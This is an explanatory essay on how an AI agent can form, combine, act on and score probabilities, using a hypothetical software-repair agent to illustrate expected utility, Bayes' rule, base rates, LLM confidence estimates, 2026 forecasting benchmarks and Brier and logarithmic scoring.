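# How an AI agent should form probabilities and act on them

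## Probabilities, utilities and the expected-value rule

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity that can deliberate and act. This is usually a person, but the definition doesn't exclude a computer program that picks its own next step. The standard theory uses two kinds of number, one for how likely the agent thinks each possibility is and one for how much it wants each result. It combines them in a rule, which the same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The philosopher Frank Ramsey outlined the idea in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave part of it an exact form in 1944, and the statistician Leonard Savage extended their result in 1954.

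The theory is normative, meaning it concerns how an agent should choose. Economists have also used it to describe how people do choose, but the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* acknowledges that the theory fits people's actual choices rather badly. That failure does not by itself count against the rule as advice.

### A choice as a table

Decision theorists break a choice into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the agent's options. States are the ways the world might be that affect the result and that the agent does not control. An outcome is what follows from one act in one state, and its description has to include everything the agent cares about.

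Suppose a client offers a software agent the job of repairing a faulty program. The agent has worked out a fix and can take the job or decline it. It receives 1 if the fix succeeds, incurs a penalty of λ if the fix fails, and receives 0 if it declines. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | The fix would work (probability p) | The fix would fail (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 1 | −λ |
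| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The states in the table's columns must not depend on the act. "The program gets repaired" would be a poor choice of state, since declining the job makes it less likely. "This fix would work" is a better choice because it is true or false whether or not the agent takes the job. The textbook chapter *Modelling Rational Agents* describes a student whose table has "will pass" and "won't pass" as its columns. Not studying looks better in both columns, because the table leaves out the effect of studying on her chance of passing. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of the theory that avoids this problem by using the probability of each result given the act.

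The probability p is the agent's degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that the fix would fail to 1 for certainty that it would work. It describes the agent's information. The fix itself either works or does not. The entries in the table are utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is by the agent's goals, and those goals need not be selfish. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each weighted by the probability of its state:

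EU(act) = P(state 1) × U(outcome 1) + … + P(state n) × U(outcome n)

"Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With p = 0.7 and λ = 1, taking the job has an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, although no single repair can yield 0.4.

### The threshold for acting

For any p and λ, taking the job has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ), which simplifies to p(1 + λ) − λ. Declining has expected utility 0. Taking the job is therefore at least as good as declining exactly when

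p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 0.5 when λ = 1, 0.8 when λ = 4 and 0.9 when λ = 9. The condition is equivalent to p / (1 − p) ≥ λ. At λ = 9, one failure cancels the gain from nine successes, so the agent needs odds of at least nine to one. An agent with p = 0.7 should take the job at λ = 1 and decline it at λ = 4, where taking it has an expected utility of −0.5.

The formula also applies when declining has a utility other than 0, because only the differences between utilities affect the choice. In *Modelling Rational Agents*, a forager assigns probability 0.8 to a mushroom being an edible paddy straw and 0.2 to it being a poisonous death cap. A good meal has utility 1, death −100 and staying hungry −1. Eating has expected utility −19.2 and declining has −1, so the forager should leave the mushroom alone even though it is probably edible. Compared with staying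 hungry, the meal is 2 better and death is 99 worse, so λ = 49.5 and the probability that the mushroom is edible would have to exceed a threshold of about 0.98 to justify eating it.

Simpler rules go wrong because they ignore either the probabilities or the utilities. An agent that looks only at the worst outcome would decline every repair that could fail. The same chapter gives the example of a farmer whose 100 sheep have drunk from a contaminated well and will die without an antidote. The antidote fails for about one sheep in a thousand. In the worst case all the sheep die with or without it, so a farmer who considered only that case would not buy it, to save money. An agent that plans only for the most likely state errs in the opposite direction and takes every job whose probability of success is above 0.5, however large λ is.

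### Utility and money

Expected utility measures how much an agent values the possible outcomes, which can differ from expected profit. Arbital's explanatory article *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates the difference with a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million. The gamble has an expected money value of $4.5 million, but a person can take the sure million without making a mistake. If the first million improves her life by 1 unit and the next four million improve it by a further x units, the gamble is worth 0.9 × (1 + x), which exceeds the sure million's value of 1 only if x is more than one-ninth. The certain million is therefore the better choice for someone whose life would improve greatly with the first million and barely at all with the rest.

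The same caution applies to λ. If a working fix earns the client $100 and a bad one costs $400, λ = 4 is right only if dollars measure everything at stake. If a bad fix also destroys records nobody can restore, the penalty should be higher.

Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed finding utilities by offering lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so the repair agent's owner can put declining at 0 and success at 1. She then asks herself what probability of success would make her indifferent between the agent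 taking the job and declining it. If her answer is 0.9, her λ is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

### Bayes' rule

Probabilities should move as evidence comes in. The rule for moving them comes from the definition of conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. The probability that Q and R are both true is the probability of Q multiplied by the probability of R given Q. Since the order of Q and R makes no difference, one can write the product either way round, set the two versions equal and divide. With H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence, the result is Bayes' rule:

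P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the repair agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that its fix works and can first try the fix on a copy of the program. It judges that the trial would pass with probability 0.9 if the fix works and 0.3 if it does not, since some bad fixes pass. The overall probability of a pass is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the trial passes, the probability that the fix works rises to 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875. If the trial fails, it falls to 0.07 / 0.28 = 0.25.

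The arithmetic is quicker with odds. The agent began at 7 to 3 that the fix was good. A pass is three times as likely from a good fix as from a bad one, so the odds become 21 to 3, or 7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.875. At λ = 4 the agent should now take the job, which it should have declined before the pass, because 0.875 is above 0.8. At λ = 9 it should still decline.

In conditionalization, an agent that has learned E adopts P(H given E) as its new degree of belief in H. This principle is separate from the formula, which relates only the probabilities an agent holds at one time.

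### Why degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms

The calculations so far assume that degrees of belief satisfy the axioms of probability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. A logical truth has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The best-known defence of these axioms goes back to Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, and it uses bets. Suppose the repair agent gives 0.7 to "the fix would work" and 0.4 to "the fix would fail", and treats its degrees of belief as fair prices. It will then pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the fix works and $0.40 for a ticket worth $1 if the fix fails. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent has spent $1.10 to receive $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. A bookmaker can construct one against any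 prices that break the axioms, and a converse theorem shows that, under suitable restrictions on the bets, nobody can construct one against prices that obey them. Arbital derives the product rule behind Bayes' rule from a similar Dutch book. Someone who prices Q at $0.60, R given Q at $0.70, and both together at $0.20 instead of $0.42 loses at least $1 to an opponent who trades ten tickets of each kind.

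Philosophers dispute how much this proves. An agent can refuse to bet. An incoherent agent would also make a sure gain if the bookmaker swapped sides on every bet, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* concludes that the trouble with incoherence cannot be that it will lead to losses. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a further objection, that an agent that cares about the net result of all its bets has no clear reason to accept each one separately. These objections succeed against the claim that incoherent agents go broke, but they are weaker against the view, held by both Ramsey and de Finetti, that incoherence is a kind of inconsistency. For example, the agent above values a guaranteed dollar at $1.10 when it comes as two tickets and at $1 when it comes as a banknote.

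The axioms are also an ideal that no real agent fully meets. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of finding the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic most people know, so by the axioms they should already be confident of it, but they aren't. Software repair has many similar cases. Whether a fix works may follow logically from code the agent has in front of it, so a perfect reasoner would be certain whether it works. An agent with limited time may not get that far, and a probability such as 0.7 can be a more reasonable report of what it has worked out than a claim of certainty.

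### What the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage prove

Bets show why degrees of belief should add up. They do not show why an agent should multiply them by utilities and pick the largest total. Von Neumann and Morgenstern approached that question through preferences between lotteries, meaning prospects whose probabilities are already known. They set four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them.
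- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: for any bad, middling and good outcome, some lottery between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same chance in each, does not reverse the preference between them.

An agent that breaks Transitivity can lose money by paying to trade from A to B to C and back to A. Continuity is more open to doubt. For the repair agent, it means λ is finite, so the agent would risk any failure, however terrible, if the probability of success were high enough. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for $10, but the *Decision Theory* entry remarks that they would cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill.

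Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Savage showed how to derive probabilities from an agent's preferences when they are not given in advance, as with the chance that a repair will work. He started from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on unknown states, and proved that an agent who satisfies his six axioms ranks acts as if by expected utility, with a single probability function representing its beliefs. Preferences reveal these probabilities because choosing between bets on the same prize shows which event the agent considers more likely. If the agent would rather win a prize if the repair works than win the same prize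 if a fair die lands on one to four, it must give the repair a probability of success above two-thirds. The theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform.

Neither theorem shows that an agent's probabilities are accurate or that its goals are worth having. An agent that gives every fix it writes a 0.95 probability of working can satisfy every axiom even if only six in ten work. Nor do the theorems establish that the agent has these particular numbers inside it. *Realism and representations in decision theory* reports the philosopher Lyle Zynda's point that whenever preferences fit expected utility with probabilistic beliefs, they also fit some other way of combining values with beliefs that are not probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go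 further and argue that such theorems can neither characterize degrees of belief nor justify the demand that agents maximize expected utility. Their criticism has force, because someone who doubts an axiom has no reason to accept what follows from it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the major challenges to the theory. The theorems do show exactly which commitments an agent takes on when it adopts the rule.

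A complete set of probabilities over just 50 logically independent statements would need more than a quadrillion entries, one for each combination of true and false. But the expected-value rule is a standard for choices and does not prescribe a method for finding the best act, so habits and shortcuts are acceptable if they lead to the right acts. Comparing p with λ/(1 + λ) is one such shortcut.

### From estimate to choice to check

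The repair agent starts with a first probability, perhaps based on how often similar repairs have succeeded, and adjusts it for the details of the job. Once results come in, its owner can score the probabilities against them and check whether the agent is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the fixes it puts at 0.7 work. If it isn't, she can try to correct the error through training. The agent then compares its probability with the threshold, allowing for the chance that its estimate is off, and takes the job, declines it or looks for more evidence. The last step is to compare what the agent reports with what it does. If it states 0.95 and still turns down a job at λ = 4, then either it is not acting on a probability of 0.95, or it is using a different penalty or a different rule.

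## Forming a first probability

The repair agent began with a probability of 0.7 that its fix would work. To reach such a number, skilled forecasters write a question that the outcome will answer, find out how often similar things have happened, adjust for the details of the case, and check the result against other estimates. The repair job serves as the example for each step below, again with invented numbers.

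### A question that events can settle

"Will the fix work?" is too vague to forecast, because the client may mean that the program stops crashing while the agent means that its tests pass. A better question specifies the test and the time period, such as "If the agent installs this fix, will the client's full test suite pass, and will the program run for 14 days without the reported fault?" Anyone who reads the logs on the fifteenth day should give the same answer. The wording also affects the probability, since a fix can pass every test on the first day and fail in the second week.

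An agent deciding whether to take a job needs to estimate how likely it is to succeed if it does. Its record includes outcomes only for the jobs it took. If those were mostly easy, its past success rate is too high an estimate for a hard job that it would once have turned down.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the new one. The base rate is the share of them in which the event happened. Forecasters start with the base rate because the vivid details of a case make it easy to overlook how often the event happens in similar cases.

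Suppose the agent has attempted 400 repairs and 320 worked, a base rate of 80%. The new job involves a timing fault, which appears only when two parts of the program happen to run in an unlucky order. The agent has attempted 20 such repairs and 12 worked, a base rate of 60%. Either class is defensible, because the larger one gives a steadier figure but the smaller one is more like the job. At λ = 2 the threshold is two-thirds, so the agent should take the job if it uses the rate for all repairs and decline it if it uses the rate for timing faults. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and the agent cannot tell from the records alone which one to use.

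If the true success rate for timing faults were 60%, the share of successes in a batch of 20 cases would typically differ from that rate by about 11 percentage points, so luck could explain a good part of the gap between the two classes. A common remedy is to add imaginary cases to the narrow class, using the broad class's success rate. Twenty extra cases at 80% add 16 successes, and the estimate becomes (12 + 16) / (20 + 20) = 0.7.

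How many extra cases to add depends on how much the agent thinks kinds of fault differ in difficulty. An agent that thinks they differ a lot might add only five, which gives an estimate of 0.64 and reverses the decision at λ = 2. With 200 timing faults on record, the same change in the number of extra cases would move the estimate by about one percentage point.

Finding good reference classes takes research, which is where software has gained most on people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take the forecaster a week. People don't have time to look up the history of almost every part of a question, as a program can, so they have to use judgement as a shortcut.

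### Adjusting for the details of the case

The agent uses Bayes' rule to adjust its starting odds for the details of the case. It multiplies the odds by each detail's likelihood ratio, which is how common the detail is among repairs that work divided by how common it is among repairs that fail. Here the agent starts from odds of 7 to 3 that its repair will work. It has reproduced the fault on its own copy of the program, which it also did before 80% of its successful repairs and 40% of its failed ones. That ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 14 to 3, a probability of 0.82. But the code has no documentation, which was true of 20% of the successes and 40% of the failures. That ratio is one-half, so the odds return to 7 to 3.

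The usual mistake here is double counting. The agent already used the fact that this is a timing fault when it chose the reference class, so it should not lower the probability again for that reason. Two details can also overlap as evidence. For example, an agent that can reproduce a fault can usually find the faulty line as well. If each detail is twice as common among successes as among failures, multiplying by 2 for each gives 28 to 3, or 0.90, which is too high because the second detail adds little to the first. The agent can safely multiply the ratios only when the details are independent of each other among the successes and also among the failures.

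### Splitting the question

The agent can make a second estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the things that have to go right. It gives 0.9 to having found the true cause, 0.9 to the change removing that cause if the diagnosis is right, and 0.8 to the change breaking nothing else if the first two hold. The product is 0.648. A fix based on a wrong diagnosis also sometimes works by luck. If that happens one time in five, it adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the total is about 0.67.

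This is close to the 0.7 from base rates, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because the same agent produced both estimates from the same bug report. Splitting is most useful when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The agent may have seen few timing faults, but it has a long record of diagnoses to draw on.

Splitting a project into requirements can introduce its own bias, by making the estimate too low. Seven requirements at 0.9 each multiply to 0.48, and a forecaster who keeps splitting can make almost any project look hopeless. The estimate will be too low if the forecaster overlooks ways to succeed without meeting every requirement, or ignores that meeting the earlier requirements makes the later ones more likely.

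### Combining estimates

Suppose two other programs examine the same job and give 0.6 and 0.97. The plain average of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.97 is 0.76. The agent could instead average in log odds by converting each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), averaging the results and converting back. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which here are 2.33, 1.5 and 32.3. Their geometric mean is 4.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83. At λ = 4, where the threshold is 0.8, the agent should decline the job if it uses the plain average and take it if it uses the log-odds average.

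The plain average is the right probability if exactly one of the three programs is reliable and the agent has no idea which. Averaging the log odds fits better when every estimate reflects some real evidence. If all three programs then update on a passed trial that triples their odds, the odds from the log-odds average also triple, as Bayes' rule requires, while the odds from the plain average generally change by a different factor.

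Averaging in log odds is also far more sensitive to extreme claims. If the third program had given 0.999, the plain average would have risen by one percentage point to 0.77, but the log-odds average would have risen from 0.83 to 0.94. A forecaster who claims certainty has infinite log odds and overrides everyone else. Log odds are therefore a poor choice for a group when no track record supports its extreme numbers.

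Both kinds of average can be too close to 50%. Suppose two programs start from the base rate of 0.7, each runs a different trial of the fix, and each sees a pass that triples the odds. Both report odds of 7 to 1, or 0.875, so any average of their reports is also 0.875. Someone who had seen both trials would be at 21 to 1, or 0.955. Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, which means multiplying the average's log odds by a number above 1 to move the probability away from 50%. This helps when the contributors have different evidence. If both programs had watched the same trial, 0.875 would already have been right, and extremizing would have made the estimate too high. Extremizing also does harm when the contributors are already overconfident.

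Doubling the log odds also gives the wrong answer when the base rate isn't 50%, because each forecaster's separate evidence moves its probability away from the base rate. For example, suppose a harder kind of repair works 20% of the time, and each of two programs sees a separate pass that triples the odds. Each program's probability is then 0.43, and the two passes together justify 0.69. Doubling the log odds of 0.43 gives 0.36, which lowers the probability when it should rise.

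### Getting a probability from a language model

A forecaster built on a language model needs a way to turn the model's output into a probability. Developers use three main methods: token probabilities, verbal confidence and agreement across repeated samples.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. A developer can use these probabilities to see how likely the model was to write its answer, but not how likely the answer is to be true. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes new experiments, gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which mean the same thing but divide the model's probability among them. Long answers also get lower probabilities than short ones merely because they contain more tokens. One variant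 avoids some of these problems by showing the model its own answer and reading the probability it gives to the word "True".

Many developers cannot use token probabilities. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, covers only models with public weights because closed models do not provide these probabilities.

Verbal confidence is the answer a model gives when asked how sure it is. Asking takes almost no effort and works with any model. Lin and colleagues say that the answers are usually overconfident, with high, round numbers, and that they depend on how the question is worded and can shift towards what the user seems to prefer. A model asked about an action also has to predict what the action will cause, and its training may not have prepared it for that.

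Sampling means putting the same question to the model several times and counting how often the answers agree. Answers can first be grouped by meaning, so that three ways of saying "Paris" count as one answer. Agreement measures how stable the model's answer is. If a misleading line in the error log points to the wrong part of the program, nine samples out of ten may identify that part as the cause, and all nine will be wrong. Sampling also multiplies the computation by the number of samples, and it is hard to apply to actions. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, while two identical calls to an outside service can return different results if something has changed in between.

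The repair agent's owner can treat these numbers as evidence rather than take them at face value. Suppose the model outputs a probability of at least 0.9 before 60% of the repairs that work and 45% of those that fail. An output in that range then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, which raises the agent's probability that a repair will work from 0.7 to 0.76.

### Tasks of many steps

A repair may take twenty steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.97^20, or 54%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance is 82%. An agent that assumes 99% when the true rate is 97% therefore overestimates its chance of completing the repair by 27 percentage points. To reach the threshold of 0.8 at λ = 4, it must succeed at each step 98.9% of the time.

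But steps are seldom independent. Suppose nine jobs in ten are easy, with 99% success at each step, and one in ten is hard, with 79%. The average step still succeeds 97% of the time, but now 74% of jobs get through all twenty steps, because the failures are concentrated in the hard jobs. If we know only that each step succeeds 97% of the time, the chance that all twenty succeed could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Lin and colleagues give a more extreme example with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a one-quarter chance that both succeed, but the true chance is one half if both need the same coin to land heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

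The probability that every step of a job succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Using this product as the probability that the whole job succeeds assumes that one failed step ruins the job. An agent that notices a failed test and tries again can have a higher chance of success.

Lin and colleagues looked for dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores. They ran two small open models and measured the correlation between succeeding at a step and having succeeded at every earlier step. It ranged from about 0.02 to 0.40, depending on the model and on what counted as a successful step. Multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the chance of finishing without a failed step for all runs longer than a few steps.

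Multiplying the confidence that a model states at each step tends to overestimate the chance that every step succeeds, because any overconfidence compounds. In another of their experiments, a model answered chains of four questions. The typical gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

An agent can instead state at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on 300 questions that it could research for up to six steps. Its stated probability averaged 17 percentage points below the actual success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth. The model's stated probabilities did not reflect that reaching the sixth step was a sign of likely failure. Runs that finished in three steps were right 77% of the time, while the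 15 runs that reached the limit were right only 13% of the time.

The more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident throughout on the same questions, by about 25 points early in its runs and 61 points late, though the late figure comes from only 13 readings. A simple formula that used only the number of steps so far came closer to Qwen's success rates than Qwen's own estimates did, although the difference was not statistically significant. The number of steps defines a reference class, so an agent on its fifteenth step should ask how often jobs that have lasted fifteen steps succeed.

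In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the methods that need less computation, token probabilities and verbal confidence, on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service work. They averaged the scores over each run of GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, then measured how often a successful run was rated more certain than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, and many were close to 0.5.

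They attribute part of the trouble to averaging, which ignores what the agent learns along the way. An agent can start out unsure, ask the customer a question and finish with good reason for confidence. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of the failed runs than of the successful ones. Better methods will be hard to develop without better data, since only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks Oh and colleagues surveyed score every turn. The models in both papers are no longer the strongest available, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones, but stronger models still face the problem of dependent steps.

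### How well human forecasters do

The main evidence that people can forecast world events well comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, most of which would be settled within months. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and randomly chose some to receive a short training in probability. Each year it put the most accurate forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together.

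Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports in *Not So Fast* that teams consistently did better than individuals. Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

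The result for teams comes from random assignment, so it is good evidence that working in a team improves forecasts. The project chose superforecasters for their accuracy and then gave them able colleagues, so their lead shows that forecasting skill exists and lasts, but not how much of it comes from following the routine above.

### AI forecasters in 2026

The strongest AI forecasters follow much the same routine. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information on each, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It led the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters, is designed to take half its questions from data series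 such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The claim of parity means that the institute could not detect a difference between the best systems and the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. A test can miss a real difference when the data are too noisy, so these results are compatible with a modest gap in either direction. The institute also last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

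Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. It also suspects that the systems copy market prices. In earlier results from the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Both objections are serious. A program that repeats the market price can be accurate but adds nothing for a user who can look up the price, and a job like the repair has no market price to copy.

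Live contests avoid the problem of an old human baseline. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, is open to both people and programs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third. In the summer contest, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Each contest has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the exact order.

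Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best programs. The score for each question depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened, and 0 means a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points a question. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between giving 70% and 69.8% to the right answer. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so the contest gives no real evidence that either team was better. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, so Good Judgment's remark that they had won every round by a large margin is out of date. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every program.

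The same contest suggests that averaging in more forecasters does not always help. A team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, a gap comparable to giving 62% where the professionals gave 70%. Adding forecasters helps when they bring new evidence or cancel one another's errors, but most of the programs ranked below the top ten evidently did neither.

These tests cover a narrow range of questions. Nearly all the questions settle within months, so success on them is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040. They also mostly ask what will happen, while an agent making a decision needs to know what would happen if it acted. Such conditional questions are hard to score because organisers learn the answer only if the condition comes true. Systems that do well in tournaments forecast elections and interest rates using searches and several models, which is a different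 task from judging their own half-finished work. The repair agent does have one advantage over the tournament forecasters, which is that it learns the outcome of every job within 14 days.

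## Scoring probabilities and measuring calibration

A single result seldom shows whether a probability was a good one. If the repair agent puts a fix at 0.7 and the fix fails, 0.7 may still have been right on the evidence. Over many jobs, the agent's owner can check its calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often the fixes work. The owner can also check its discrimination, which is its ability to give higher probabilities to the fixes that work than to those that fail.

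A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the reverse is also possible. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who states 50% every day is calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. The same is true of anyone who always states the base rate. A forecaster who states 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one separates the days perfectly, but each number is off by 25 percentage points. A listener who knows the forecaster's record can easily correct for this by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%, but no such correction can make a constant 50% more useful, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days.

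Suppose the owner gives the repair agent 100 practice jobs and has it install every fix, even the ones it doubts, so that she can see whether each one works. Forty of them do.

| Stated probability | Fixes | Fixes that worked | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

The agent discriminates to some extent. It is calibrated when it states 0.2 and overconfident when it states 0.8.

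### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If the agent gives a fix a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 if the fix works and 0.64 if it fails. At a probability of 0.2, these penalties are swapped. The agent's penalties over 100 predictions add up to 22, so its Brier score is 0.22. If it had stated 0.4 every time, it would have scored 0.24.

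A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. If the agent believes a fix will work with probability q and reports r, its expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q

= (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's report affects only the term (r − q)², which is smallest when r = q.

A linear score, which uses the absolute difference between probability and outcome, is not proper. An agent that believes q and reports r expects a penalty of q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + (1 − 2q)r, which falls as r rises whenever q is above 0.5. An agent that believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1. This matters especially when developers use scores as training rewards, because a linear score would train a model to report only 0 and 1.

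The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It is also proper, because the expected penalty −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r) has its minimum at r = q. On the practice jobs the agent scores 0.639 and a constant forecast of 0.4, the base rate, scores 0.673, so the agent does better than the base rate on both scores.

The two scores differ most when the stated probability is near certainty. Suppose 97 of 100 fixes work. Stating 0.999 instead of 0.99 for all of them barely worsens the Brier score, from 0.0295 to 0.0299, but raises the logarithmic score from 0.148 to 0.208. At a penalty of λ = 500, the threshold for acting is 0.998, so an agent should decline all of these jobs if it believes 0.99 and take them all if it believes 0.999. An owner with that much at stake has good reason to use the logarithmic score. Its drawback is that a single failure after a claim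 of certainty gives an infinite penalty, however good the rest of the record is.

Neither score makes honest forecasting the best strategy in every contest. If only the top forecaster wins a prize, exaggerating a forecast can raise the chance of coming first, even though it worsens the expected score.

### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

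Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the mean squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when that probability was given. For the practice jobs it is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02. Lower reliability is better, despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination and is the mean squared gap between those observed frequencies and the base rate of 0.4. Here it is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and depends only on the jobs. Subtracting resolution from reliability and adding uncertainty gives 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

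The agent therefore improves on the base rate by 0.04 through discrimination and loses half of that through overconfidence. If it had stated 0.6 instead of 0.8, it would have scored 0.20. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two terms. Their calibration score is Murphy's reliability, and their refinement score is his uncertainty minus his resolution, which is 0.20 here. The refinement score is the lowest Brier score anyone could get by changing the agent's stated probabilities while keeping the jobs in the same groups.

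Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions can be misleading because the uncertainty term depends on the questions. If 95% of jobs work, an agent that always states 0.95 scores 0.0475 without distinguishing the jobs that will work from those that won't. That is far better than the repair agent's 0.22, but only because the jobs are easier to forecast.

### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the ROC curve

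A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The repair agent has one point on the diagonal, at 0.2, and one below it, at a stated probability of 0.8 and a frequency of 0.6. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) reproduces diagrams from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, where 9% of the 107,962 forecasts in the 10% group had come true by June 2019. The diagram needs to show the number of forecasts beside each point so that readers can tell a large group like this one from a few forecasts that were right by luck.

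Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. For the repair agent, ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. An agent that always states the base rate has an ECE of zero.

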